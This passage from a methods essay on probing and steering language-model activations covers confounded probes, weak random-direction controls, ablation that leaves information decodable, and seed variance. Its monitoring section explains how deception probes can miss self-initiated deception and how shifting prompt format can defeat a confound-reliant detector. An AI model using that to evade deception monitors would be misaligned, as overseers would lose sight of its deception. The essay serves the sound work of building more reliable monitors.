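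A probe trained jointly on several datasets can succeed on all of them even if they share no representation of truth. Suppose one feature is +1 for true factual statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for sycophantic answers, while a second feature encodes the truth of sycophantic answers in the same way and is 0 for factual statements. Probes trained separately on the two datasets have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each performs at chance on the other dataset. A joint probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both perfectly, although the two encodings have nothing in common. Ying and colleagues define a truth direction by what it can classify, so (1, 1) counts as a general truth direction under their definition. A researcher could check whether the encodings share anything by training on all but one of the datasets and testing on the one left out.

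Ying and colleagues also found that cosine similarity predicted transfer much better when weighted by the covariance of the test data, with an R² of 0.98 rather than 0.56. The weighted cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on that kind of data and is nearly always right, its scores almost match the labels, so the correlation must predict how well the other probe does. The result is a good reason to distrust ordinary cosines, but it doesn't explain why transfer fails.

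### Detectors and explanations

A joint probe that combines unrelated features may work well for monitoring. Monitoring is a case of what Hebart and Baker call decoding for prediction, so a monitor can use a confound as long as it continues to accompany deception. Kumar suggests using the probe for instructed lies to flag models operating under deceptive instructions, even when their answers are correct. A probe that detects only what a reader could find in the text can also be useful, because it takes much less compute than having a second language model read every conversation.

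A detector that relies on a confound can fail when the confound's link with the target changes. In the numerical example, the format-only feature flags 70% of harmful prompts and 30% of harmless ones, because 80% of harmful prompts are lists. If attackers switch to prose until only 20% of their prompts are lists, it flags 30% of harmful prompts, the same share as for harmless ones. The link can also break without an attacker. Many researchers want a deception probe for models that deceive on their own initiative, and those models have no system prompt telling them to lie.

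A detector therefore needs testing on the mixture of data it will be used on, and on plausible changes to that mixture. Matched data alone would give the wrong error rates. The share of flagged answers that are deceptive also depends on how common deception is. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and flags 1% of honest ones, as in the weakest result of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, only about 9% of the flagged answers will be deceptive.

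Even a confound that always accompanies deception must be ruled out before a probe's accuracy counts as evidence that the model represents deception. If an instruction to lie preceded every deceptive answer a model ever gave, a probe for the instruction would be a perfect detector of deception. Researchers would have to separate the two, for example by testing models that receive the instruction and ignore it. Conversely, a probe that fails as a detector on new data does not show that the model lacks the representation, since training on one narrow dataset may have led the probe to rely on the wrong features.

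## Steering and ablation: which comparison shows that a direction matters?

Researchers use steering and ablation to test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Given a direction w of length 1, steering replaces each activation h with

h + α·w,

where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the activation's component along w:

h − (w · h)·w.

Steering tests whether pushing a model's activations along a direction is enough to change its behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations' component along that direction. The direction usually comes from a probe or a difference in means, so a confound in the probing data also affects the intervention.

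### How the confound enters the intervention

Suppose the activation in the numerical example has 5,120 dimensions. One dimension encodes harmfulness with strength 1, another encodes format with strength 3, and all contain noise. Harmfulness and format still correlate at 0.6, so the means of harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 in the harmfulness dimension and by 2 × 0.6 × 3 = 3.6 in the format dimension. Scaled to length 1, the difference-in-means direction has a component of 0.49 along harmfulness and 0.87 along format, even though the researcher computed it from harmfulness labels.

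The researcher now steers the model and measures how often it refuses. The table shows how far steering with each direction at α = 1 moves the dimension that controls refusal.

| Direction | If refusal depends on harmfulness | If refusal depends on format |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful minus harmless, all prompts | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Harmful minus harmless, lists only | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Lists minus prose, all prompts | 0.20 | 0.98 |
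| Lists minus prose, harmless prompts only | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Random (typical size) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The direction in the top row has more than 30 times the effect of a random direction in both columns. This comparison therefore shows that the direction affects refusal, but not whether it does so through harmfulness or format. Comparing it with a format direction can distinguish the two cases, as long as the researcher computes the format direction within one class. A format direction computed from all prompts also contains some harmfulness, because most lists are harmful.

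The direction computed from lists alone applies matching to steering, so it does not exist when the two variables coincide.

Another way to expose a confound is to keep the direction and change the task. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) did this for contrastive activation addition (CAA), which steers along the mean difference between contrasting examples. It compared each CAA direction with five random directions of equal length. The standardised effect averaged 4.94 with the original encoding of the answers and about 0 with the encoding reversed. The second average could be near 0 because the direction mixes an answer's meaning with its code, or because models respond in opposite ways. Two further encodings, direct and opaque, gave 5.49 and 4.71, so the effect was not limited to the original encoding. Comparison with random directions alone would not have revealed the failure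 under reversal.

### What each comparison holds fixed

| Comparison direction | What it shares with the tested direction | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | Size of the push | The tested direction lies where activations vary most, or carries a confound |
| Random, equal activation variance | Amount of variance that ablation removes | A confound |
| Orthogonal to the tested direction | Length only | The same as for a random direction |
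| Fitted to shuffled labels | Data and fitting method | A confound |
| Fitted to the confound | Data, fitting method and the confound | The target, or a confound nobody measured |

Most studies use random directions of equal length as controls, drawn isotropically, so every orientation is equally likely. These are weak controls when activations vary mostly in a few dimensions. Suppose ten of 5,120 dimensions hold 90% of the variance, in equal shares. A random direction has on average only 0.2% of its squared length in those ten, so steering along it barely resembles any natural difference between prompts. Ablating it removes about 0.02% of the variance, whereas ablating one of the ten main dimensions removes 9%, about 460 times as much. A direction for an irrelevant property could easily have a larger effect than such a control.

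*SteerCheck* (2026) therefore also draws random directions from the space of the top eight principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Like a typical difference in means, these random directions involve the dominant dimensions, but their variance may differ from that of the tested direction.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tried to match the variance directly in a study of small sequence models. He drew 10,000 candidate directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe direction, aiming to match it within 20%. Ablating these removed at most 0.4% of the models' above-chance accuracy. However, most of the probe directions had tens of times the variance of a random one. Even if a single dimension held all the variance, the top 200 of 10,000 isotropic directions would average only about seven times the variance of a typical one. Jiang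 widened the 20% band when too few candidates fell inside it, so many of the controls probably had much less variance than the probe direction, unless he drew the candidates in some other way.

An orthogonal control is a random direction with any component along the tested direction removed. In 5,120 dimensions, removing that component leaves the random direction almost unchanged, because the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 0.014.

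Shuffling the labels often gives a more comparable direction. For a difference in means, the shuffled direction reflects only chance differences between two random groups of prompts, which are largest where the activations vary most. In the case above, about 90% of its squared length would lie in the ten main dimensions, compared with 0.2% for an isotropic direction. As with probes, though, a direction whose effect comes only from format would still have a larger effect than this control.

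With paired prompts, the usual way to build a null direction is to flip the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging. *SteerCheck* warns that this null direction can stay aligned with the real one. Suppose each pair's difference consists of a part common to all pairs and an equally long part of its own. Averaging with random signs shrinks both parts by about the same factor, so the null direction typically has a cosine of about 0.7 or −0.7 with the real one, however many pairs there are. If the researcher then rescales it to full length, it steers strongly with or against the real direction, and a real effect may not stand out from the null.

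Directions of equal length can also disrupt the model to different degrees. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) controlled for this by choosing random directions that changed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the CAA direction did, as measured by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The study also used shuffled labels and random directions of equal length, with 20 directions for each control. Across 109 steering settings, CAA moved the behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero. CAA's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length controls in 72.5% of settings. General disruption therefore does not explain the average effect, but none of the three controls would reveal a confound in the contrasting examples.

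### The steering test for types of reasoning

Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B along the difference between the mean activations assigned to two types of reasoning. They added this direction at every token position in layer 32 while the model answered questions it had previously got wrong. The model answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of equal length. The difference in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.286).

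The test used at most 15 questions, and both percentages are consistent with a total of exactly 15. If there were 15, the real direction corrected six answers and the random directions corrected an average of 4.75. The 95% confidence interval for six out of 15 runs from about 16% to 68%.

With 20 random directions, p can fall below 0.05 only if the real direction beats all of them. A direction that corrects 60% of such answers in the long run, nearly twice the random rate, would do this in only about 56% of experiments of this size, assuming the answers are independent. With a true rate of 50%, it would do so in about 29%. The test would often miss a large effect. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the small scale but conclude that the geometry has no functional link to reasoning, a conclusion that a p-value of 0.286 cannot establish here.

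The outcome measure is a problem that more questions would not fix, because the hypothesis concerns the type of reasoning but the reported percentages count correct answers. Steering could move a model from deduction towards induction without helping it solve a deductive problem. Any disturbance also gives the model another attempt at a question it got wrong. Guessing would correct 25% of the answers to four-option questions and 50% of those to two-option questions, so the 31.7% for random directions is not surprising. Sahoo and colleagues also measured how often steering changed the type of reasoning, but they report only that the rates were comparable.

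In another test, they added two steering directions at once, each towards a different type of reasoning. The output collapsed in every case, as it did with all ten pairs of random directions. They interpret this as evidence that the size of the added vector matters and its direction does not. But the collapse rate was at its maximum in both conditions, so it cannot show whether direction makes a difference.

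A significant result would also have been ambiguous. Each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so the steering direction couldn't be computed within a single format. Steering along it could therefore have changed the answers by making a logic problem look more like a science question.

### Information that survives ablation

Researchers often read a large loss of performance after ablation as evidence that the model needs the property, and no loss as evidence that the model does not use it. Both inferences assume that ablation removes the information, but Jiang gives an example in which it does not. An activation stores the same binary property twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first number. Ablation changes the activation to (0, y), so the original probe fails, but a new probe can recover the property from the second number. Although the information is still present,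 the model fails if later layers use the first number and is unaffected if they use the second.

To find out how often this happens, Jiang trained four-layer networks on three tasks and probed for the answer to each. The parity task is to determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones so far. The S₃ task is to track a sequence of rearrangements of three objects. The Dyck-2 task is to determine how deeply the brackets at each position are nested. The networks were a transformer, two versions of the state-space model Mamba, and two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), each with 128 numbers per activation and trained with four seeds.

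After one direction was removed, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. For Mamba on Parity, probe accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. Removing the direction reduced the models' performance by only 0–4.9% on Parity and S₃ but by close to a third on Dyck-2, which looks like evidence that they used the property only on Dyck-2. But a new probe could still decode the property on all three tasks, so the removal had not erased it. An appendix instead gives performance losses on Parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the size of the single-direction effect is uncertain. This uncertainty does not affect the finding that a retrained probe can still decode the property.

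Jiang then used INLP, which repeatedly removes probe directions, to remove up to 100 directions from the small networks and up to 256 from pretrained models. He compared this with removing the same number of random directions. In the table, "performance lost" is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappeared. The last two rows are for Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model with 768 numbers per activation that Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks.

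| Task and model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Performance lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 46% | 0% |
| S₃, transformer | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 97% | 4% |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 93% | 59% |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.54 (0.50) | 71% | 2% |
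| Dyck-2, Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.42 (0.09) | 92% | 42% |

These losses reverse the conclusion from single directions on Parity and S₃. But for the four-layer networks they are less surprising than they seem, because most of these results come from the last layer, which is usually followed only by a normalisation step and a linear output layer. If no linear probe can decode parity from the last layer, the output layer should not be able to either.

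The Dyck-2 result for the transformer is more informative, because Jiang removed the directions after the first layer and three more layers could have recovered the information. Removing any 100 of the 128 directions does great damage, but when only 32 are removed, removing the probe directions reduces performance by 83% and removing random ones reduces it by 4%. This comparison matches the number of directions but not their variance. INLP can also remove features that only correlate with the target, so the drop in performance shows that the model needs something in the removed space, but not that it needs bracket depth itself.

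The 46% for Mamba on Parity is an average over very different runs, with a standard deviation of 40 points. In one run, a new probe scored only 0.514 after INLP removed 23 directions, but the model's performance did not drop. Since this was the last layer, the normalisation step may have made the information linear again, or the new probe may have missed it. A retrained probe scoring at chance is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of linear erasure, and it does not test for nonlinear information.

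Standardising dimensions before fitting a probe can also make an ablation effect look misleadingly close to zero. Jiang standardised each dimension, and converting the probe direction back to the original scale gives more weight to dimensions that hardly vary. In pretrained Mamba on Parity, activations varied about as much along the resulting direction as along a random one. Ablating it lowered performance by 0.02%, but the edit was too small to test whether the model used the information.

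Ablating at the layer with the best probe can also miss the effect. In a pretrained Mamba model on Dyck-2, probe accuracy peaked at 99.0% at layer 23, but ablating the probe's direction there lowered the model's performance by 0.67 percentage points, compared with 46.3 points at layer 19.

### When removal makes the error worse

A direction can have a larger effect than every random control and still not play the role the researcher expected. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Early in training, Pythia-160M favored the repeated name, choosing correctly between the two only 31.7% of the time. A linear decoder could detect from the activation at the second "John" that the name had already occurred. If the decoder's direction caused the error, removing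 it should have raised accuracy.

Removing the decoded direction lowered accuracy to 29.0%, and removing four times as much lowered it to 23.0%. Accuracy changed little when the researchers instead removed a direction fitted to shuffled labels, one orthogonal to the decoded direction, or any of five random directions, all scaled to length 1. The comparison suggests that the decoded direction has a specific effect, but if it caused the error, removing it should have raised accuracy.

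The evidence for that specific effect is moderate, because a single removal changed the result on a net eight of 300 prompts, and the researchers fitted the direction on those same prompts. Removing four times as much goes beyond ablation, since subtracting more than the whole component pushes the activation to the opposite side. Directions of equal length produce edits of equal size only if the researcher subtracts the same multiple of each. If the procedure instead removes each activation's own component along the direction, a random direction will usually produce a much smaller edit.

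In another experiment, a random control had almost the same effect as the real intervention. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the whole activation at the second "John" with one from a prompt that had a different name there. This raised the model's preference for the right answer (the difference between the two names' raw scores) by 0.953, while a random vector of equal length raised it by 0.920. Most of the effect therefore came from destroying the original activation, and the content of the replacement made little difference. A tie with a random control like this one doesn't show that the original activation is unimportant.

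They used a stricter comparison for attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. They selected a set of heads that appeared to copy the repeated name, and replaced each head's output with its average over prompts without a repetition. As controls, they built 200 sets of other heads from the same layers, matched on six measures that included attention to each name and the size of the head's output. In the official Pythia-160M, replacing the selected set's outputs raised the preference for the right answer by 1.092, while no control set raised it by more than 0.056. In a separately trained copy of the model, the increase was 0.319 for the selected set and 0.316 for the best control set. On a stricter measure that added a third name, the best control set scored 0.250 and the selected set 0.240. The evidence that these particular heads matter is therefore strong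 for the official model and much weaker for the copy.

### Matching the rest of the edit

Some interventions do more than add or remove a direction, so the comparison has to preserve everything except the part under test. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, examined steering with a conceptor, a matrix C that summarises how activations vary when a trait such as sycophancy is present. The intervention is

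m + β·(I − C)·(h − m),

where I is the identity matrix, m is the mean activation with the trait present, and β is a scaling factor. Multiplying by I − C shrinks the directions in which trait activations vary most. But with β = 2 and the usual setting of C, the whole operation lengthened every direction, because the doubling outweighed the shrinking.

Comparing this intervention with the unmodified model would mix the effects of the matrix C with those of m and β. The researchers therefore set only C to zero and compared the result with the full intervention on 480 pairs of responses, covering four traits and three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The texts differed in 285 pairs, but the average trait scores differed by at most 5.25 points out of 100, and all 12 confidence intervals included zero. Some intervals were wide enough to allow a moderate effect, so C may still matter, but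 the success of the whole intervention is not enough reason to attribute a change in the trait to the matrix.

A separate experiment in the same study compared concept erasure with random projections. A new probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 on the original activations. Removing one direction with LEACE lowered this to 0.663, while removing one random direction left it at 0.893. Removing 20 directions with INLP lowered it to 0.669, while removing 20 random directions lowered it only to 0.891. The random projections removed as many directions as the erasure methods did, and came from the space spanned by the data, but Razdan and Balamurugan did not match the size of the edit.

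That mismatch probably matters little for this result, since a new probe can adapt to a large edit that leaves the relevant information intact. It would have mattered more if the researchers had measured the model's behaviour, because a larger edit can disrupt the model regardless of what information it removes. They generated no responses after erasure, so the lower probe accuracy doesn't show that the trait became less common in the model's answers.

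### Removing within-class variation first

An unreviewed forum post describes an attempt to remove the confound from the difference-in-means direction without measuring the confound. The method finds the main direction in which activations vary within each class, projects it out, then computes the difference in means. This is a simple form of whitening, which reduces the influence of high-variance dimensions.

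The numerical example shows why this can work. Each class contains both lists and prose, so the variance among prompts of the same class is 9 × (1 − 0.36) + 1 = 6.76 in the format dimension, compared with 1 in the harmfulness dimension. The main within-class component is therefore format, and projecting it out changes the difference-in-means direction from mostly format to harmfulness alone.

In Gemma-2, ablating the ordinary difference-in-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. When the main within-class component was projected out first, ablation lowered the rate by 17 points. A researcher using the same activations could therefore conclude that the model relies on a refusal direction or that it doesn't, depending on whether they made this correction. For sycophancy in Llama-3, the correction changed nothing, which would be expected if the removed component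 was almost perpendicular to the difference in means.

The reversal in Gemma-2 is consistent with a confound, but the method removes whatever varies most within the classes, which could also be the target. If harmful prompts differed mainly in how harmful they were, projecting out that variation would remove harmfulness. Ablating only the discarded component would help identify what the correction removed. Attributing the 17-point drop to refusal would also require comparing the corrected direction with directions of equal variance and with directions for likely confounds such as prompt length.

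## What a few random seeds can and cannot show

Dahiya and Blondin found strong evidence that a set of attention heads matters in the official Pythia-160M, but much weaker evidence in a separately trained copy. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since training a model, splitting the data and drawing a random control all depend on random numbers, which are fixed by a seed. Researchers often repeat an experiment with three or five seeds to show that the result is stable, but this tests stability only across the random choices that the seed changes.

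### What a seed changes

| What the seed changes | What a small spread between seeds shows |
|---|---|
| Data split | The result does not depend on which prompts train the probe |
| Probe initialisation | The fitting procedure arrives at similar probes each time |
| Draw of a random control | One random direction or set of heads is typical of the others |
| Text sampling | The model's answers to the same prompt get similar scores |
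| Training of the model | Models trained again in the same way would give a similar result |

A small spread in accuracy from one source of variation is no evidence that the spread from other sources is small. For example, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so changing only the probe's initialisation should give almost identical accuracies, even if the result is unreliable in other ways.

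*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies how language models represent the correctness of their answers, used three seeds to vary the data split and text sampling in its probing experiments. The probes' AUROC had a standard deviation below 0.02 in 10 of 11 models. The spread was below 0.01 for transfer within a domain but about 0.20 for transfer between datasets in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. The steering experiments used a single seed and relied on 617 held-out examples instead. That many examples give a precise estimate for one steering direction, but they don't show whether a direction fitted to another split would work as well.

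A probe's accuracy can have a standard deviation of zero across seeds and still be very uncertain. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had an accuracy of 0.625 at all three training seeds. Every accuracy in that comparison is a multiple of 1/48 after rounding, which suggests a test set of 48 items. If so, the choice of test items alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about seven percentage points. Varying the seed without changing the test set does not measure this error.

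Some studies change several things with each seed. The three-seed replication in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) varies the split and the probe's initialisation together, so it measures their combined effect but cannot show which of them matters. Each of the five seeds in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) redraws the prompts, the training split and the control directions, while the evaluation prompts stay fixed. An average can be stable across seeds even when the individual results are not: for one random control, the average over pairs of models stayed between −6 and −1 at every seed, but the standard deviation across seeds within a pair was 28 points.

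### Adding up the sources of variance

To separate the sources, a researcher has to vary them independently. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, did this for small agents that learn to find an object in a maze-like grid. He trained each type of agent with 30 seeds, tested every agent on the same 64 maps, and repeated each test three times with new random numbers for the agent's actions. His model of the outcome for seed s on test item i in repetition r also applies to probes if the items are prompts:

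y = μ + a_s + b_i + (ab)_si + e_sir.

Here μ is the overall mean, a_s is the effect of the seed, b_i is the difficulty of the item, (ab)_si allows some items to be easier for some seeds, and e_sir is the noise left when the same network repeats the same item. With n_s seeds, n_i items and n_r repetitions, the variance of the mean is

σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_seed×item/(n_s·n_i) + σ²_noise/(n_s·n_i·n_r) + σ²_item/n_i.

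The last term counts only if the claim extends to new items. It contains no n_s, so adding seeds does not reduce it. For an agent without memory, Reveron-Fonseca estimated the four variances as 0.0032, 0.0184, 0.1313 and 0.0911. Inserting them with 64 maps and one repetition gives these standard deviations for the average success rate:

| Training seeds | For the same 64 maps | For new maps |
|---|---|---|
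| 1 | 7.4 points | 8.3 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 0.7 points | 3.8 points |

Going from 10 to 100 seeds makes the result much more precise for these maps but does little to support a claim about maps in general. A researcher who retrains a probe many times but always tests it on the same few prompts has the same problem.

Turning scores into yes-or-no verdicts adds noise. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, meaning its success rate had passed a threshold twice in a row. When he replayed the saved networks with new random numbers, the verdict changed for eight of the 30 agents with memory. He calculates that detecting a 10-point difference between two types of agent takes 11 seeds using the success rate, but 93 using the verdict. Counting the seeds with a significant probing effect, instead of averaging the effect, probably wastes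 information in the same way.

### Three, five and ten seeds

The usual 95% interval for a mean is

mean ± t·s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation across n seeds and t comes from Student's distribution, which allows for the fact that s is itself an estimate. The half-width of the interval is about 2.5 standard deviations with three seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got benchmark scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 63 to 85. The best and worst seeds differed by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting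 one of 3.2 points about 40.

The t-interval also assumes roughly normal variation, but two of these runs nearly coincide and the third collapsed. Three runs are too few to estimate how often runs collapse. If the true rate were one in three, there would be a 30% chance that none of the three runs collapsed, and the researcher would then probably report a very small standard deviation.

The interval for the difference between two controls is wider still, unless the researcher pairs the runs. Suppose a probe averages 74% after matching and 70% after residualisation, each with a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. If the two controls use different seeds, the standard error of the difference is 3·√(2/n). If they use the same seeds, the researcher can subtract the scores seed by seed. If the paired scores have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their differences is 3·√(2·(1 − ρ)),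 which is 1.9 points for ρ = 0.8. The table gives the 95% interval for the 4-point difference.

| Seeds per control | Unpaired | Paired, ρ = 0.8 | Paired, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.8 to 10.8 | −0.7 to 8.7 | −6.5 to 14.5 |
| 5 | −0.4 to 8.4 | 1.6 to 6.4 | −1.3 to 9.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 to 6.8 | 2.6 to 5.4 | 1.0 to 7.0 |

With five seeds, pairing runs by seed can determine whether the interval for the difference excludes zero. But pairing helps only if the seed changes something that raises or lowers both scores together, such as a test split that is hard under either control. Reveron-Fonseca paired agents with and without memory by seed, but the interval for the difference was 20.8 to 29.5 points, about as wide as unpaired runs would have given. The two networks have different architectures, so sharing a seed apparently did not make their results more alike.

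### Drawing the random control again

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) checks how much the result of a random control depends on which heads are drawn. The study looks for the attention heads behind induction, the ability to predict B after a sequence such as "A B … A". It removes the heads that appear responsible and, as a control, removes the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers. Xu first drew each control once, then repeated one comparison with eight more draws on three models. The table gives accuracy at predicting B, and its last four columns cover only the new draws.

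| Model | Nothing removed | First draw | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.40 | 0.75% | 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.49 | 3.85% | 15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 8.20 | 0.65% | 28.30% |

On OLMo 1B, the first random draw of heads was typical, so one seed would have been enough. On Pythia 1B, removing random heads at first appeared to make the model nine times as accurate, but no later draw had as large an effect. The lowest seven of the eight new draws average about 5% accuracy, close to the accuracy with nothing removed. The lowest draw eliminated 84% of the accuracy, nearly as much as removing the induction heads did. Depending on the seed, a researcher could have concluded that removing random heads greatly improves accuracy, has no effect, or greatly reduces it. Xu looked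 for a mechanism behind the ninefold increase, found no consistent one, and attributes the increase to seed variance.

Xu recommends at least five seeds when the control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one seed adequate when the effect is small and in one direction. This saves computation, but it means the first draw determines whether more are run. On Pythia 1B, most draws would have looked unremarkable, and the testing would have stopped there. Xu also applies the rule inconsistently. In the main OLMoE experiment, removing the four selected heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 0%, but a single random control lowered it to 1.30%. That is a large effect for a control, but the eight further draws don't test it because they match a set of heads chosen with a looser threshold.

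The standard deviation between draws matters more here than the uncertainty of their mean, because the question is whether the selected heads stand out from individual random sets. Even with nine draws, the empirical p-value cannot be below 0.1.

The number of random seeds a control needs also varies between architectures. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) compares image models with brain recordings and uses untrained networks as the control. The untrained vision transformer's results hardly changed with new random weights, while those of two older architectures, ResNet and VGG, changed more. The averages for untrained ResNet and VGG still fell below those of the trained networks.

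### Training the model again

Most probing studies use one trained copy of each model. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories mixed with a code-word recall task. All six copies learned the task, but the method selected different attention heads in each. In one copy, it selected four heads in the first layer, and removing them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%. In another, it selected four heads in the last two of the eight layers.

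These two copies may be more alike than the selected heads suggest. Removing the first copy's four heads from the second copy lowered accuracy from 53% to 25%, about as much as removing the second copy's own selected heads did (27%). Xu concludes that both copies use the first-layer heads. But the random control heads for the second copy came only from the last two layers, so the drop could also reflect general damage to the first layer.

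Training a large model repeatedly takes a lot of compute, so researchers have published sets of models trained from different seeds. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) released 25 copies of BERT-base, along with a bootstrap method for calculating uncertainty from several copies. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to the existing one for each of five Pythia models, which range from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each new seed changes both the initial weights and which examples go into each training batch.

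Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic, and found that the representations remained similar across seeds. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was also generally consistent, but agreement between seeds on individual answers was only about 0.5 by the end of training, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement). A probe for a broad grammatical category may therefore give similar results for any seed, but a finding about particular prompts may depend on the seed.

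Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss. A researcher who picked three of those ten runs at random would miss both outliers 47% of the time. The suite stops at 410 million parameters, so it doesn't show how stable larger models are.

### Seeds run after a configuration was chosen

Researchers often try many layers and settings, choose the best, and then run several seeds of the winner. The variation across those seeds does not include the uncertainty from choosing the winner. Suppose a researcher tests 100 steering configurations, none with a real effect, on one set of held-out prompts. Measured gains vary with a standard deviation of 1 from how well each configuration happens to suit these prompts, and 0.3 from the seed. The winner will have a measured gain of about 2.6 on average. Five new seeds on the same prompts will give about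 2.4 ± 0.4, which looks conclusive, although the expected gain on new prompts is zero.

Guérand and Nguyen (2026) used a search of this kind in *Topological Steering*. Their method builds a steering direction from selected clusters of activations, and they measure how much better it separates harmful from harmless prompts than the ordinary difference in means does. They tried many random configurations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refined the best ones, ran the leading candidates on additional seeds, and discarded those whose average gain was too small. They then chose among the remaining candidates by their effect on the model's answers.

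Five runs of the winning configuration, each with a different seed, gave gains from 0.0075 to 0.0127, with a 95% interval of 0.0065 to 0.0119 for the mean. Guérand and Nguyen take this as evidence that the gain is not run-to-run noise, which is reasonable for that one configuration. But the search had ranked configurations by the same gain on held-out activations, and the five seeds came from the stage that eliminated weak candidates. The interval doesn't account for this selection. In their separate comparison of six models, the same Llama model gained only 0.001 at its best layer, far below the interval. The settings may have differed between the two experiments, but the interval doesn't cover that source of variation either.

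In that comparison, the gain is positive for all six models, but each gain is taken from the best of 13 layers. If the sign at each layer were an independent coin flip, at least one of the 13 would be positive 99.99% of the time. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but six positive results are still weak evidence of a real gain.

One solution is to hold out data from the selection. Reveron-Fonseca set aside 64 new maps and tested the agents on them only after finalizing the analysis. Another solution is to repeat the whole search, including the choice of layer, with each seed, so that the spread across seeds includes the uncertainty from the selection.

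### What stays the same at every seed

A probe that relies on format will rely on it at every seed. In the numerical example, a new seed changes the split but not the link between format and harmfulness, so the format-only feature scores about 70% each time. With 200 test prompts per seed, the standard deviation of the score is about 3 points, and ten seeds give an interval of roughly 68% to 72%. More seeds would narrow the interval but would not show that the score comes from format.

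Reveron-Fonseca's agent with memory beat his agent without it by 25 points on average. It was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other. But the agent with memory could also count steps, which helps because each episode has a time limit and the reward shrinks with time. When he gave an equally large agent without memory the time step as an input, its success rate on the reserved maps was 91.7%, compared with 95.0% for the agent with memory and 65.1% for the same memory-free design without the time step. The 30 seeds established that the difference was real, but it took a different control to show that most of it came from knowing the time.

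Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) make a similar distinction for circuits, the small sets of components thought to carry out a task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, they distinguish variance due to resampling the data from sensitivity to choices of method, such as how the researcher disturbs the input or averages the scores. They searched for a circuit on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, then varied the method on fixed data, and found that both could change the circuit substantially.

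In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced the first kind of variation with a better search method. Rewording the prompts still changed the circuit, which they attribute to the model using different circuits for different templates. If they are right, running more seeds on one template would make us more certain of its circuit but wouldn't reveal the circuits for other templates.

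Researchers should therefore report seed variance and sensitivity to the control separately. Suppose a researcher runs the format-only probe with five seeds under each condition, and the scores average 70% without a control and 50% after residualisation, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. Pooling the ten scores gives a mean of 60% and a 95% interval of about 52% to 68%, which contains neither average.

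## Checking and reporting sensitivity to the control

To find out how much a conclusion depends on the control, a researcher has to run several controls and know beforehand what each would do to a real effect. The methods described so far can be combined as follows.

1. State the claim. It may be that the activations carry the information, that they carry it beyond a named confound, or that the model uses it.
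2. Draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, covering the target, the source of the prompts, every suspected confound and the activations. The source may cause both the label and the layout, so it calls for a control. The model's response comes after the activation, so regressing out its length is risky.
3. Measure how well each confound predicts the target by giving it to the same classifier with the same splits, as in Görgen and colleagues' Same Analysis Approach. If a confound predicts the target perfectly, collect new prompts before going further.
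4. Test the candidate controls on planted data, where the right answer is known.
5. Write down the controls, layers, seeds and measure of success before looking at any real score.
6. Run every control that is still defensible.
7. Report the score for each control at each seed, and say which conclusions hold in every cell of the table.

### Why a significance test cannot clear a confound

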